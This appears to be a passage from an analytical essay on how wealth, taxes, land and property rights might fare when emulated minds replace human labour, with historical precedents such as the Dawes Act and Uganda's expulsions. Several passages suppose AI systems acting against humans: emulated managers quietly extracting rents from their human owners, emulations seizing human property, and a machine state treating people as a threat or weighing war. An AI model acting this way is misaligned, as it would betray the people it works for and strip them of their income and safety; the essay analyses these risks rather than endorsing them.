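The economist Thomas Piketty argued in 2013 that wealth tends to concentrate over generations because the rich save more and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past. A worker with two hands gains little from a third hammer, so as capital accumulated, returns fell and wages rose. They expect this correction to fail once machines can supply the labor as well as the tools.

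Trammell and Patel suggest that the Gini coefficient for income might settle at about 0.95 if, after the transition, everyone saved at the same rate, earned the same return, paid the same tax rate and suffered no shocks. The highest coefficient on record is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. If the rich continued to save more or earn higher returns, inequality would keep growing, and nearly everything would eventually belong to the heirs of those who were richest at the transition. They conclude that only a steep, worldwide tax on capital could prevent this, with especially high taxes on large inheritances.

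The economist Brian Albrecht disputes both the forecast and the remedy. In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), he argues that labour's share of income would fall to zero only if machines were perfect substitutes for people or if capital grew without limit. Unlimited growth is hard to sustain because fast progress makes equipment obsolete. If hardware loses 30 per cent of its value each year and savers want a 3 per cent return, new machines must earn 33 per cent a year forever. Emulations weaken this objection because they would be close to perfect substitutes for humans in desk work, and machines in an economy that doubled every month would easily earn more than 33 per cent a year while that growth lasted.

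Albrecht's point about taxes is stronger. Suppose savers insist on earning 4 per cent after tax. If the government takes half of all capital income, investments must earn 8 per cent before tax, and nobody builds machines that would earn less. Workers then have fewer machines to work with, so their wages fall. An international agreement would stop savers from moving their money abroad, but they could still spend it instead of investing. This is a good reason not to tax capital heavily years before wages collapse. After the collapse, however, the main drawback of the tax would be slower growth, which people with no other income might gladly accept.

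In *Dos Capital*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz asks why inequality should matter if everyone has plenty. He would happily take a thousand times his current wealth while other people owned galaxies. He does worry that great wealth turns into political power, and he thinks people without capital or useful labour would die unless others gave them something. But he expects a very small tax to be enough, if anyone can enforce it.

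A rough calculation supports him, except at the start. Paying $10,000 a year to each of eight billion people would cost $80 trillion, about two-thirds of what the world now produces. If output doubled every month and living costs stayed the same, the payments would equal about 1 per cent of output after six months and less than 0.1 per cent after ten. If output doubled every year, they would fall to about 1 per cent after six years.

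### Hanson's tax and his insurance

In 1994 Hanson suggested that if voters demanded protection from emulations, politicians should tax emulations and their copies instead of banning them, and pay the people who would otherwise lose. Wealth would grow more slowly than with untaxed emulations but faster than with none. He thought the losers would be hard to identify in practice. In a footnote he added that, if each copy counts as a person, the policy would be "a tax on the poor, paid to the relatively rich".

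How much the tax would hurt emulations depends on who bears it. An emulation whose wages cover only hardware and power could not pay it, so employers would have to pay it on top of her running costs and would make fewer copies. The tax would therefore reduce the number of emulations more than their standard of living. Emulations who earned more than their running costs would bear some of the tax themselves, and Hanson's warning that very heavy taxes could provoke revolt would apply to them.

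He preferred that people protect themselves beforehand, for instance by selling a fraction of their future wages in return for shares in mutual funds. His later insurance plan develops this idea by splitting a unit of a global index fund, worth $100 for example, into two certificates. The holder of the first gets the unit if automation suddenly takes most jobs before a set date, and the holder of the second gets it otherwise. Together the certificates are always worth the same as the unit. If investors put the chance at 5 per cent, the first certificate costs roughly $5, and workers can buy it as insurance. Investors who buy the second earn a higher return than the plain fund offers, provided the jobs survive. No insurer can go bankrupt, because the fund already holds the assets it will pay out.

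Hanson estimates that insuring a $30,000 job against a 1 per cent annual risk would cost about $300 a year. At fair odds, this buys a payout of one year's wages. If the economy doubled every month, that would be more than enough, because a fund of only about $3,100 would provide $2,500 a month to live on. If it doubled every year, the fund would have to be about $50,000, so the insured worker would run out of money.

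The certificates could also pay out too late. Hanson's draft defines the event that triggers payment as a fall in the labour force participation rate from above 35 per cent to below 10 per cent in less than ten years. That rate includes people who are looking for work, so it might stay above 10 per cent for months after pay had collapsed. Hanson points out that workers could sell their certificates early if investors could see the event coming. But people with no spare money could not buy certificates. Hanson suggests that employers, cities or regions might buy them on people's behalf, though he admits that he has not yet persuaded anyone to pursue the plan.

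### Where the income would end up

A tax raises money for long only if it falls on something that continues to earn income. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, compare proposals on this basis. They write output as

Y = (αK^θ + (1 − α)S^θ)^(1/θ)

S = (βH^ω + (1 − β)AI^ω)^(1/ω)

K is physical capital, including computers and robots. S is thinking work, which combines human work (H) with the work of software (AI). θ is negative, so production needs both physical capital and thinking work. If ω is negative, software is only a tool for people. If ω is between 0 and 1, software can do every essential task alone. Emulated minds count as part of AI, and the computers that run them count as part of K.

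Income flows to the owners of the essential input that grows most slowly, because owners of the plentiful inputs compete for that input. If α is 0.5 and θ is −1, one unit each of K and S produces an output of 1, and half of it goes to the owners of physical capital. Increasing S to 99 units while K stays the same raises output only to 1.98, and 99 per cent of it goes to those owners.

While some essential tasks still require people, human work is the input that grows most slowly, and it keeps a large share of income. Once software can do every task, physical capital becomes the slowest-growing input and its share approaches 100 per cent. Emulations fit this pattern well because a firm can copy a mind almost for free but needs a computer to run each copy. But if thinking work and physical capital grew at the same rate, their shares of income would stay the same under the formula.

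On this account, a tax on the use of AI software would soon raise very little. In the example, a 50 per cent tax on all income from thinking work would eventually collect 0.5 per cent of output, while the same tax on physical capital would collect 49.5 per cent. Growiec and colleagues therefore favour either spreading the ownership of capital or paying everyone from taxes on capital income.

| Proposal | How it works | Main weakness |
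|---|---|---|
| Universal basic income | The state pays everyone an equal, unconditional sum | Depends on the tax that funds it and on regular increases |
| Universal basic capital | Everyone holds an equal claim on the income of a fund of company shares | Inequality returns if people can sell their claims |
| Permits for computers and robots | Governments cap production, sell permits and pay out the revenue | Needs close monitoring and agreement among countries |
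| Land tax | Landowners pay according to the value of their sites | Natural resources earn only about 5 per cent of income |
| Consumption tax | People pay when they spend | Misses output that machines use for their own purposes |

No country has permanently adopted a universal basic income, although trials have mostly found little effect on how much people work. Marinescu (2025) adds in *Resilient by Design* that discouraging work matters less if jobs become scarce and stay scarce. One plan for universal basic capital would make large firms transfer part of their shares to a public fund. Unlike a tax, this changes who owns the capital. Growiec and colleagues suspect that if owners kept their capital but paid high taxes on it, they would hide it, move it abroad or lobby for smaller payments.

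Korinek and Lockwood (2026) compare taxing autonomous AI to harvesting. The best rate depends on how much humans discount the future, because output taken now cannot grow and yield more tax later. With monthly doubling, a dollar invested in January could be worth thousands by December, but people with no savings could not wait that long. Growiec and colleagues report that Korinek and Lockwood favour consumption taxes while wages are declining, because a constant rate does not discourage saving. Emulations would complicate this, because they would spend nearly all their pay on hardware and power. Counting this spending as consumption would make the tax another version of Hanson's tax on copies.

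A basic income would also need a rule about who qualifies. If emulations qualified and the payment exceeded the cost of running one, clans (families of copies) would make more copies to collect it. One payment per clan would stop this but leave each member of a large clan with almost nothing. If only humans qualified, emulations would be funding payments to people much richer than themselves.

All these schemes can distribute only what the state can collect. Growiec and colleagues point out that, for a country's residents, capital owned by autonomous machines is like capital owned by foreigners, because the income goes to someone else. If emulations owned 90 per cent of a country's computers, its human residents could divide only the income from the other 10 per cent. Inequality among them might fall while all of them lost income. A government can tax foreign-owned factories in its territory,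 and it could tax emulation-owned computers too, as long as the emulations obeyed it.

### A fixed payment and a share of capital income

Suppose a country produces $6,000 a month per resident, of which $4,000 is wages and $2,000 is income from capital. Then all wages stop, and capital income begins to double every month. The government could promise every resident $1,000 a month, or it could pay residents half of all capital income, which would also come to $1,000 each at first.

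| Months after wages stop | Fixed payment | Half of current capital income | The same, paid three months late | Half of capital income, if the tax slows growth to 50% a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| 3 | $1,000 | $8,000 | $1,000 | $3,400 |
| 6 | $1,000 | $64,000 | $8,000 | $11,400 |
| 12 | $1,000 | $4.1 million | $512,000 | $130,000 |

The payment tied to current capital income would replace the average lost wage after two months. Even if the tax slowed growth considerably, that payment would be 130 times the fixed payment after a year. The fixed payment would still buy food and shelter if their prices stayed the same. But if rents doubled every three months, a room that cost $500 at the start would cost $8,000 a year later.

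In an economy growing this fast, delays in calculating payments would make them much smaller. A tax office that used the previous year's accounts would pay only $1,000 in the twelfth month, no more than the fixed payment. Universal basic capital would avoid this problem if the fund passed on its income as it arrived.

### Taxing capital that can move

If only one country taxed capital, it might lose that capital quickly. Investors rarely need to move old machines, because they can build new ones elsewhere. Trammell and Patel imagine an investor with equal amounts of capital in two countries, one of which raises its tax. If capital earns 5 per cent a year and the investor puts all the income into the other country, that country will have twice as much of the investor's capital as the first after around a decade. If capital earns 100 per cent a year, this takes less than a year. If capital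 doubled every month, it would take about 18 days.

Tax havens usually have small economies, so other countries can now pressure them with little economic harm to themselves. If production didn't need local workers, a haven could attract so much capital that its economy outgrew those of the countries trying to punish it. Trammell and Patel therefore think a worldwide tax is necessary, but admit that agreement would be hard to reach.

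Taxes might be easier to collect if emulations crowded into a few cities to limit signal delay, as Hanson forecasts. A firm that left for a cheaper country would lose easy contact with its customers and suppliers, and the government could tax the city's high rents because the land can't move. Trammell and Patel acknowledge that taxes on urban land can raise more than the 5 per cent that natural resources earn, because moving a whole city is difficult. But the revenue would go only to the few governments that had such cities. People in other countries who had no savings would depend on foreign aid.

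### Whether help would come in time

A legislature that had to act before monthly doubling began would have ambiguous evidence. Leicht and Ball (2026), in *Betting on Humans*, warn that the first signs of lasting job losses would look much like the disruption of an ordinary industrial revolution. The legislature could deal with this by passing a law that set payments in advance and started them automatically when, for example, wages fell below a stated share of national income.

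Writing such a law would still take time. The Argument's *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI* says any new universal programme involves difficult choices about eligibility and oversight, and recommends unemployment insurance, which every American state already has. AI Frontiers' *We Need a New Kind of Insurance for AI Job Loss* objects that many freelancers don't pay into social insurance and can't expect benefits from it, and that social insurance programmes often run short of money.

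Temporary benefits might still help a great deal if growth were very fast. American states usually pay unemployment benefits for up to 26 weeks, long enough for an economy that doubles every month to grow about 64-fold. A government could borrow to cover the gap. At 80 per cent interest a month, $1,000 borrowed at the start would become a debt of $34,000 after six months. By then, half of capital income in the example above would bring in $64,000 a month per resident. If the economy doubled annually, six months of benefits would end before output had risen by half.

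### Who could insist on being paid

People without wages or capital would have to rely on votes, threats or goodwill. *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI* argues that replacing labour reduces society's incentive to care about humans and entrenches those who already hold power. Mowshowitz concludes that once people have no leverage, any transfer to them is charity, whether from a government or a private donor.

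Trammell and Patel are more hopeful about democracy. They suggest that ordinary people might keep some power because they could do damage, for example with engineered viruses, even if the economy no longer needed their work. The AI researcher Jan Kulveit replies in a comment on their essay that such weapons threaten humans far more than they threaten a state that runs on machines. A state might then treat a large human population as a danger to be reduced. His argument applies especially to emulations, which no biological virus could infect.

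Some critics Mowshowitz quotes doubt that even the rich would keep their property. In Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition*, Ben Thompson finds it odd to imagine such capable AI still obeying the property laws of 2025. If he is right, spreading ownership would not help people, because nobody would honour their claims.

If property law held, people without savings would be safer receiving capital before the transition, while voters could still demand it, than relying on payments afterwards. Once they owned it, anyone trying to take it would have to attack property rights that many emulations also relied on. A claim that its holder could not sell might give weaker protection, because a later government could treat it as a welfare benefit and cut it. A government that bought shares gradually with tax revenue would disturb existing owners less than one that seized them in an emergency, when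 emulations might be looking for a precedent for seizing property.

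## Would humans keep their share of wealth and land under secure law?

In his growth model, Hanson finds that human incomes could rise rapidly "if humans retain a constant fraction of capital". Later, in *The Age of Em*, he expected that fraction to fall while total human wealth rose fast. The fraction could fall even if courts upheld every deed and share certificate, because emulations could accumulate wealth faster than humans.

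### How the human share changes

The human share is human wealth divided by all wealth, so it grows at the rate of human wealth minus the rate of total wealth. If humans earn no wages, that gives

growth of the human share = r − c − f − t − g

Here r is the return humans earn on what they own, c is what they consume, f is the fees they pay to managers and other intermediaries, and t is the taxes they pay, minus any payments they receive from the state. All four are measured per month as fractions of human wealth. The last term, g, is the growth rate of total wealth, including everything emulations own.

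An economy that doubles every month grows at a continuous rate of 69 per cent a month, which compounds to 100 per cent over the month. Suppose humans earn that 69 per cent on their wealth but lose 7 percentage points to consumption, fees and taxes. Their wealth then grows at 62 per cent, about nine-tenths of the economy's rate, and their share of the total shrinks by 7 per cent a month. After ten months total wealth has grown 1,024-fold and human wealth 512-fold, so the human share has halved. It halves again every ten doublings. The share held by the couple whose fund grows 1.8-fold a month halves faster, every six or seven months, even before they spend anything.

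How much this matters depends on what people want to buy. Someone who starts with $10,000 and keeps pace with other humans has $5.12 million after ten months. If refrigerators still cost $500, she can afford 10,240 of them instead of 20, and she has no reason to care about her share. But factories can't make more lakeside land. If buyers as a group keep spending the same fraction of their wealth on land, its price rises with total wealth. After ten months, a plot she could have bought for $10,000 costs $10.24 million, and she can afford only half of it.

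People could live on a small share of the land for some time. One per cent of the Earth's habitable land would give each of eight billion people 125 square metres, enough for a small house but far too little to grow food. If the human share of land, like the share of wealth, halved every ten months, it would reach 1 per cent after five and a half years. Hanson expects the emulation era to end well before then. The danger during that era depends on whether the share could fall much faster.

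### Where the lost share would go

Humans' share of wealth can fall only if someone else saves. If humans own everything and emulations spend all their pay, high fees and extravagant living by humans slow the growth of human wealth and total wealth equally, so the human share stays at 100 per cent. The near-subsistence wages that Hanson forecasts would therefore protect human owners, because an emulation who spends her whole wage on hardware and power has nothing left to invest. Humans would lose share only to emulations who earn more than they need and save some of it.

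Modest differences in saving would take years to matter. If emulations started with 1 per cent of all wealth, and each month their wealth doubled while human wealth grew 1.8-fold, they would need about 44 months to own half.

In 1994 Hanson expected selection to favour lineages that reinvest well, but he also described how interest rates seem lower to a fast mind. To an emulation running at 1,000 times human speed, a return of 69 per cent a month feels like less than 1 per cent a year. An emulation with ordinary human impatience might therefore prefer to spend, while humans would have a strong reason to save at such a high return. Humans' advantage would fade as patient lineages came to hold more of the emulations' wealth.

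Humans' share would also depend on how much risk they take. Trammell and Patel discuss the Kelly rule, a formula for how much to stake to maximise the expected logarithm of one's wealth. Suppose an investment each month either returns four times the stake or loses all of it, with equal chances. Someone who stakes everything every month soon has nothing. Staking a third of one's wealth gives the fastest typical growth, about 15 per cent a month, while staking a tenth gives about 8 per cent. If everyone saves at the same rate and can buy the same investments, nearly all wealth eventually belongs to people who roughly follow the rule. Hanson expected selection to produce much the same attitude to risk in emulations. Humans with no wage to fall back on might sensibly be more cautious, and their share would shrink as a result.

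Slow decisions would also reduce the growth of an owner's wealth. A fund that held only cash for three days out of every 30 would grow at nine-tenths of the economy's rate, even with no fees or taxes. Hanson expects firms to use equipment that wears out sooner, so owners would have to reinvest more often. Standing instructions would reduce delays, but only for investments that somebody had foreseen.

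New firms could reduce humans' share much more. Beren (2024), in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, argues that most growth in an economic revolution comes from new firms in new sectors, which a fund of existing companies misses. The successful ones often need little outside money because they can reinvest their profits, so their founders keep most of the ownership. Trammell and Patel add that such firms have a reason to stay private when their value lies in secret technology, because small investors cannot judge what the firms are worth and publishing the details would destroy some of the value. Clans could finance their own members, and Hanson expects private firms to find more support among emulations than they do now.

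Trammell and Patel think founders will stop making new fortunes once the entrepreneurs are machines that somebody owns. Free emulations would own themselves, so new fortunes would keep appearing and would belong to them. The LessWrong post *How much of their original capital did the French nobility retain* lists three conditions that have let the public profit from shares: prices tend to rise, investors have enough information, and a stake is easy to defend. Of these, secure law guarantees only that a stake is easy to defend.

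Beren calls it "essentially mathematically impossible" for incumbents to keep control of a growing economy unless they capture all the new value, since their share shrinks with every round of growth in which others capture some of it. That is true, but if others capture only a small fraction, the incumbents' share takes a long time to fall much. The table below assumes that humans start with everything, the economy doubles every month, newcomers take a fixed fraction of each month's new wealth, and existing owners divide the rest in proportion to what they hold.

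| New wealth that goes to newcomers | Human share after 12 months | Human share after 24 months | Growth of human wealth over 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 94% | 89% | 15 million-fold |
| 10% | 54% | 29% | 4.9 million-fold |
| 50% | 3% | 0.1% | 17,000-fold |

Beren guesses that incumbents today capture less than half of new value, but gives no measurement. If that guess held for emulations, the human share would fall to 1 per cent in about 16 months, within the era Hanson describes.

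### Managers who act against owners

Human owners would need emulated managers, since no human could run a firm whose staff think 1,000 times faster. Economists call such a manager an agent, and they call what she gains from knowing and doing things her employer cannot see an agency rent. For example, she might, without breaking the law, persuade the shareholders to approve a generous bonus scheme. If the scheme gave managers new shares equal to 5 per cent of the total every month, the original owners would hold only 56 per cent of the firm after a year.

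Hanson doubts that smarter agents would serve their employers worse. In Overcoming Bias' *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, he argues that agency losses probably grow in proportion to the activity, so an owner who gets twice as much done loses about twice as much. Economists' models usually assume perfectly rational agents already, and the losses in them are typically modest. He suspects that a rich twelve-year-old, such as a king or queen who must hire people to run the kingdom, would do better with more capable candidates. A reader on Overcoming Bias objected that agents in politics betray the people they serve all the time, and that the economic literature assumes institutions strong enough to stop them. Hanson replied that some models pair less rational employers with perfectly rational agents and still don't produce huge losses, but he agreed that this literature usually leaves out norms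 and laws.

Ownership would shift even if losses grew only as fast as wealth. If managers took a tenth of every return and saved it, the human share would halve every ten months, as in the first example. *What can the principal agent literature tell us about AI*, a LessWrong post written with Tom Davidson, argues more generally that rents of ordinary size can accumulate until the agents have more influence than humans. It adds that existing models give little indication of how large those rents would be. Hanson grants that paid AI agents could save and eventually control most capital.

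Competition would limit the rents managers could collect, because anyone could hire a copy of a good manager, and there could be thousands of copies. Retired emulations running on slow hardware would also depend on faster managers, so demand for trustworthy funds would be large, and humans could invest in the same funds. Hanson also describes an auditing method that only emulations could offer. A copy of a trusted person enters a sealed computer, examines secret information, and sends out a single yes or no. A human investor could use this method to check a private firm's accounts or technology without learning its secrets, which would reduce cheating by managers and help open private firms to outsiders.

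### What would set the price of land

Ordinary goods sell for about what they cost to make, but nobody makes land. Fresh Economic Thinking's *Why does land have a positive value?* describes it as a perpetual right to a scarce asset that can produce income. If rents grow steadily, its price is

price = next rent payment / (interest rate − growth rate of rents)

Suppose a site rents for $1,000 a month. With interest at 5 per cent a year and rents rising by 2 per cent a year, it sells for about $400,000. If investors can earn 80 per cent a month elsewhere and the rent stays the same, the price drops to $1,250. If the rent instead rises by 60 per cent a month, the price is $5,000.

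Land far from any emulation city could sell for almost nothing, even if it remained as pleasant to live on as before. Tenants with some savings might be able to buy a home there for the price of a few weeks' rent, unless buyers expected a city to reach it soon.

Rents in the cities would depend on how much emulations would pay to be near one another. Hanson expects the centres to hold the tallest buildings, the densest hardware and the faster minds, with cooling pipes filling about half the volume. He suggests that auctions could replace zoning, with firms bidding for combinations of space, power and cooling. A human who wanted to keep a garden in the centre would have to outbid those firms or already own the site.

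A city's location is partly an accident. Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On Housing Density And Prices* suggests that if the Dutch had built their capital on the island of Conanicut instead of Manhattan in 1624, Conanicut might now be a city of ten million people and Manhattan an empty rural area. Human landowners would gain enormously if emulations settled on their land, and perhaps nothing if the emulations settled 100 kilometres away. A fund that held land in many places would make its investors less dependent on luck.

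Land offers humans as a group some protection against dilution. In Trammell and Korinek's model, land keeps its 5 per cent share of income however much capital accumulates. In such an economy, humans who kept all the land would continue to receive land's share of world income, even if they lost all their company shares and machines, and no matter how fast emulations saved.

Trammell and Korinek note that if other inputs were poor substitutes for land, land's share of income would rise towards 100 per cent as those inputs grew. But the limited supply of land would also stop growth. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 and a starting share of 5 per cent, land would earn half of all income once the other inputs had grown 19-fold, but without new technology output could never exceed 20 times its original level. Landowners therefore could not take most of the world's income while the economy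 kept doubling for a year.

### When humans would be priced out

Someone who owns her home and a field does not have to outbid anyone for them, but a tenant does, and savings may not protect him for long. Suppose the couple who need $5,000 a month spend $1,000 of it on rent, and their fund grows 1.8-fold each month. If the rent stays constant, they get richer every month as long as they start with more than $6,250. If the rent doubles every month, they eventually run out of money however much they start with. A fund of $10,000 runs out in the seventh month, $25,000 in the sixteenth and $100,000 in the twenty-ninth. Many people have less than any of these sums. Milanovic and Ranaldi (2026), in *Capitalization of the World*, find that only 27 per cent of the world's population had more than $100 of capital income in 2020.

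Rents outside the cities would rise like this only if emulations or their machines wanted the same land. Even if emulations stayed in their cities, they could need land far outside them to generate energy. A farmer who can either grow wheat on a field or lease it for solar panels will choose whichever pays more. Unless machines became more efficient, panels could cover all the world's land within about nine months of monthly doubling, so food could become expensive even far from the cities. Expansion into space would relieve the pressure on land, but Beren expects large structures there to take centuries, and Hanson thinks fast emulations would find space travel unbearably slow.

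### What a land tax would change

A reader of Astral Codex Ten explains that under a tax on land value, buyers pay less for land because they must also pay the tax, and owners lose money by holding a plot idle while its price rises. A tax of 80 per cent of the land's rent would cut its selling price to about a fifth.

The tax would remove the protection that humans living among emulations get from owning a home. Suppose the land under a woman's house would rent for $1,000 a month now and, as a site for computers, for $64,000 a month after six doublings. Without the tax, she could ignore the offers and stay, but with an 80 per cent tax on that rent she would have to pay $51,200 a month or leave.

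Whether humans gain overall depends on who receives the revenue. If the government divides it equally among human residents, anyone who owns a site of average value gets back what she pays, and people who own no land gain the most. If it spends the money on hardware for emulations, homeowners have to move and tenants get nothing. A legislature could prevent forced sales by exempting a small home plot for each person, though this would reduce revenue.

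### How long old fortunes have lasted

Beren's historical example is the landed aristocracy, which entered the Industrial Revolution with most of the capital and control of the government, just as factories, canals and railways needed enormous investment. Within 100 to 200 years it had little or no influence, after violence in some countries but peacefully in many others. Beren argues that this happened partly because landlords could judge the value of farmland better than the value of industrial sites. Farm yields were predictable, so landlords could set rents that took nearly all of a tenant's surplus. They could not tell what a site was worth to a factory owner, and they competed for his business, so he kept much of the gain. Aristocrats kept more power in countries that failed to industrialise fully, but those countries then grew more slowly than others.

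This argument includes no figures for what any family or class owned, and it treats secure ownership as one thing, although legal systems protect owners in different ways. The Texas Law Review article *How the Gentry Won* describes how American law departed from English law by making land easier to sell, favouring owners who used it, and giving landholders less protection from creditors. An estate that creditors cannot seize will probably stay in one family longer than one they can, even if the law protects both equally well against theft.

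Evidence on invested wealth is more encouraging for large owners. Piketty found that from 1980 to 2010 America's biggest university endowments earned unusually high returns, and that returns rose with the size of the fund. According to Trammell and Patel, he attributes this to large funds being able to hire better managers and choose from more investments. Endowments also have no heirs to squander them. Trammell and Patel think periodic splurges have been an important limit on family fortunes, though trusts that restrict spending can already prevent some splurges.

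Spendthrift heirs would hardly matter in an economy that doubled every month, because the era Hanson describes would end before most people's children inherited anything. Competition from new firms would matter far more, since its effect depends on how much the economy grows rather than how many years pass. World output doubled about five times in the twentieth century. At that pace, the one or two centuries over which the aristocracy declined would correspond to five to ten months of monthly doubling.

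Existing humans would start with one advantage over the aristocrats, because they would own shares, patents and machines as well as land, and could buy funds that cover many industries. But the aristocrats could think as fast as industrialists, go into business themselves and marry into the new fortunes. A human could come closest to joining the emulations by having her brain scanned, and the first scans would destroy it.

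## Do groups that lose economic importance keep their property?

Hanson expects humans to fare like pensioners, while Caplan thinks emulations with ordinary minds would probably turn on human owners. History has precedents for both outcomes: Britain's aristocracy declined without anyone seizing its estates, but other groups have lost nearly everything to settlers, a revolution or a single decree. Six cases, chosen because they ended differently, give some idea of what protects an owner.

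### Foragers and Native Americans

The closest precedent for a new growth mode is the spread of farming. *100 ancient genomes show repeated population turnovers in Neolithic Denmark* (Allentoft, Sikora and colleagues, 2024) covers skeletons spanning 7,300 years. A single population of foragers had lived in Denmark for more than 4,000 years when farmers of Anatolian descent arrived about 5,900 years ago. Ancestry, diet and vegetation then changed abruptly. Local foragers contributed less than about 10 per cent of the later farmers' ancestry, and some farmers had none. A few foragers joined the newcomers. One, known as Dragsholm Man, had local forager ancestry but ate a farmer's diet and was buried with farmers' goods.

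DNA shows who left descendants, which is only a rough guide to who kept land. Allentoft and colleagues do not know how the foragers disappeared. The foragers may have resisted the farmers for a long time first. Farming stopped short of Denmark for more than a thousand years, possibly because the foragers were numerous along its rich coasts and used to armed conflict. The farmers lasted only about 1,000 years before migrants from the eastern steppe replaced them almost as completely as the farmers had replaced the foragers.

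Foragers elsewhere did better. According to *Paleogenomic Evidence for Multi-generational Mixing between Neolithic Farmers and Mesolithic Hunter-Gatherers*, farming spread gradually in the Baltic region and the population gained little or no ancestry from incoming farmers, so the foragers there apparently took up farming themselves. *A genomic Neolithic time transect of hunter-farmer admixture in central Poland* finds that foragers who had not mixed with farmers lived alongside them as late as 4300 BC.

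The losses of Native Americans are much better documented. *Effects of land dispossession and forced migration on Indigenous peoples* (Farrell, Burow and colleagues, 2021) compares the historical and present lands of most tribes in the contiguous United States. The tribes' combined area has shrunk by 93.9 per cent, or by 98.9 per cent if land that several tribes shared is counted once for each of them. About 42 per cent of the tribes have no recognised land today, and the rest hold an average of 2.6 per cent of their former area. Forced moves averaged 239 kilometres. The study measures historical lands in whole counties and present ones in much smaller census blocks, which may exaggerate the loss, but gaps in the historical record probably understate it.

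Legislation caused much of this loss. The Dawes Act of 1887 divided reservations into individual plots and opened much of the remaining land to settlers. By an often-cited estimate, the tribes lost 90 million acres under the act, about two-thirds of the land they still held in 1887.

Native peoples were once valuable to the colonial powers as trading partners and military allies. The United States needed them much less after 1815, when Britain no longer competed with it for their support. *The case for AI property rights*, a blog post by guive, describes how Thomas Jefferson's government had encouraged tribes to adopt modern farming, expecting they would need less land and could give up the rest without harm. The Cherokees adopted modern farming, but Andrew Jackson's government removed them to Oklahoma anyway. In guive's view this harmed Americans too, because other tribes then had less reason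 to take American offers seriously.

### Russia and Uganda

Russian nobles were in decline before the revolution, having sold more than a quarter of their land between 1877 and 1905. In November 1917 the Bolsheviks abolished their ownership of the rest without compensation, and peasants divided up the estates within months. The nobles were little more than 1 per cent of the population. The army that might have defended them consisted mostly of peasants, many of whom deserted to claim a share of the land.

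Between 1918 and 1921, the Bolsheviks also nationalised industry, requisitioned crops and banned private trade. guive recounts that Lenin had predicted that within half a year the country would be socialist and the greatest state in the world. By 1921 large-scale industry produced about a fifth as much as in 1913, though two wars caused part of the collapse. Lenin then allowed private trade again, but he did not return the estates.

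Uganda's Asians lost their property while they were still economically important. Most were descendants of people who had come from South Asia under British rule. They made up less than 1 per cent of the population but dominated trade and manufacturing. In August 1972 the military ruler Idi Amin gave most of them 90 days to leave. Between 50,000 and 80,000 people left with little more than they could carry. The government redistributed about 5,650 firms, farms and estates, many of them to soldiers and supporters of the regime. Few of the new owners could run what they received, and manufacturing output fell by roughly two-thirds over the next seven years. A later government returned thousands of properties, mostly in the 1990s.

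### British landowners and present-day pensioners

In the 1870s about 7,000 people owned roughly four-fifths of the land in the United Kingdom. In 1846 Parliament had ended the tariffs that kept grain prices high, and when cheap American grain arrived in the late 1870s, farm rents fell by about a quarter. The top rate of estate duty, a tax on inheritances, then rose from 8 per cent in 1894 to 40 per cent in 1919 and 80 per cent in 1949. Many families sold land. The historian F. M. L. Thompson estimated that a quarter of England changed hands between 1918 and 1921, though later historians put the figure much lower.

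Still, the campaigner Guy Shrubsole estimated in 2019 that the aristocracy and gentry owned about 30 per cent of England. Even in Ireland, where tenants and landlords were bitterly divided, the British government mostly lent tenants the money to buy the land, and from 1903 it paid landlords a bonus for selling. Landowners had time to move their wealth into shares and marry their children to industrialists' children, and they controlled the House of Lords throughout.

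Pensioners have kept even more. In the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, people over 65 have average incomes just under 90% of the national average, although few of them work. But much of this income comes from promises that a legislature can change. The US Supreme Court ruled in 1960 that workers have no property right in their future Social Security benefits. Greek governments cut pensions repeatedly after 2010. In 2008, Argentina took over private pension accounts worth more than $20 billion and offered state pensions in exchange.

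### What the owners who kept property had in common

| Group | Shared law and kinship with the rising group | Relative numbers | Military weight | Did the rising group need them? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danish foragers | None known at first | Unknown | Perhaps enough to delay the farmers | Apparently not | Little trace in later ancestry |
| Native Americans | Treaties, but few family ties | Increasingly outnumbered | Strong until about 1815 | At first, as allies and traders | Lost over 90% of their land |
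| Russian nobles | Same state, few family ties | About 1% | Lost when the army collapsed | No | Lost all their land |
| Ugandan Asians | Same state, few family ties | Under 1% | None | Yes | Lost nearly everything, with some returned later |
| British landowners | Same law, frequent intermarriage | A tiny minority | Considerable | Partly | Kept much of it, selling the rest gradually |
| Pensioners | Same law, the workers' own parents | About a fifth of the population | None | No | Kept incomes close to the average |

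Shared law combined with family ties is the only feature that matches the outcome in every case. Shared law alone did not protect the property of Russian nobles or Ugandan Asians. British landowners kept their property despite being a tiny minority, and pensioners keep theirs without soldiers or useful labour. Being needed did not protect the Ugandan Asians, perhaps because the people who decided to expel them expected to receive their firms without bearing the cost of the expulsion.

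Six chosen cases are very weak evidence, however. A feature assigned to each group by coin toss would match all six outcomes once in 64 attempts, so someone who considered 40 such features would have almost an even chance of finding at least one perfect match. The ratings in the table are also judgements made with the outcomes already known. Other cases fit less well. For example, guive points out that some Indian royal houses kept their lands until 1948 under British rulers who were not their kin. Also, none of the six groups faced a rival that could double its wealth in a month.

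The comparison still helps show how the position of humans might change. When emulations first appeared, humans would resemble British landowners in that they would share a legal system with the emulations, be related to many of them, and own the land and hardware the emulations needed. A year or two later, humans might be more like Native Americans in the later nineteenth century, outnumbered and militarily weak, with little to offer that emulations could not make. The British landowners had generations to adapt and intermarry, but humans would have perhaps a few dozen months.

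### Promises that cannot bind

American governments signed treaties with Native nations and later broke many of them. Economists call the underlying difficulty a commitment problem. A deal that would benefit both sides fails because both know that one side will later have no reason to keep its promise.

The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson used this idea in 2000 to explain why European elites gave ordinary people the vote. In a crisis, the poor can threaten revolution. The rich can offer them money, but can stop paying once the threat has passed. The vote is much harder to take back, so extending it makes the promise of redistribution believable. One of their main examples is Britain, which widened the franchise in 1832, 1867 and 1884. On this account, British landowners avoided a revolution partly by giving up some of their control over taxes.

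The problem would be harder with emulations because power would be shifting permanently towards the side that had to make the promise. Suppose humans and emulations share an income of 100 a month, and a war would permanently destroy a fifth of it and give the winner the rest. Humans have a 70 per cent chance of winning now but only 10 per cent next month. By fighting now, they could expect an average of 56 a month (0.7 × 80). From next month, emulations could expect 72 a month from a war (0.9 × 80), so they would have no reason to leave humans more than 28.

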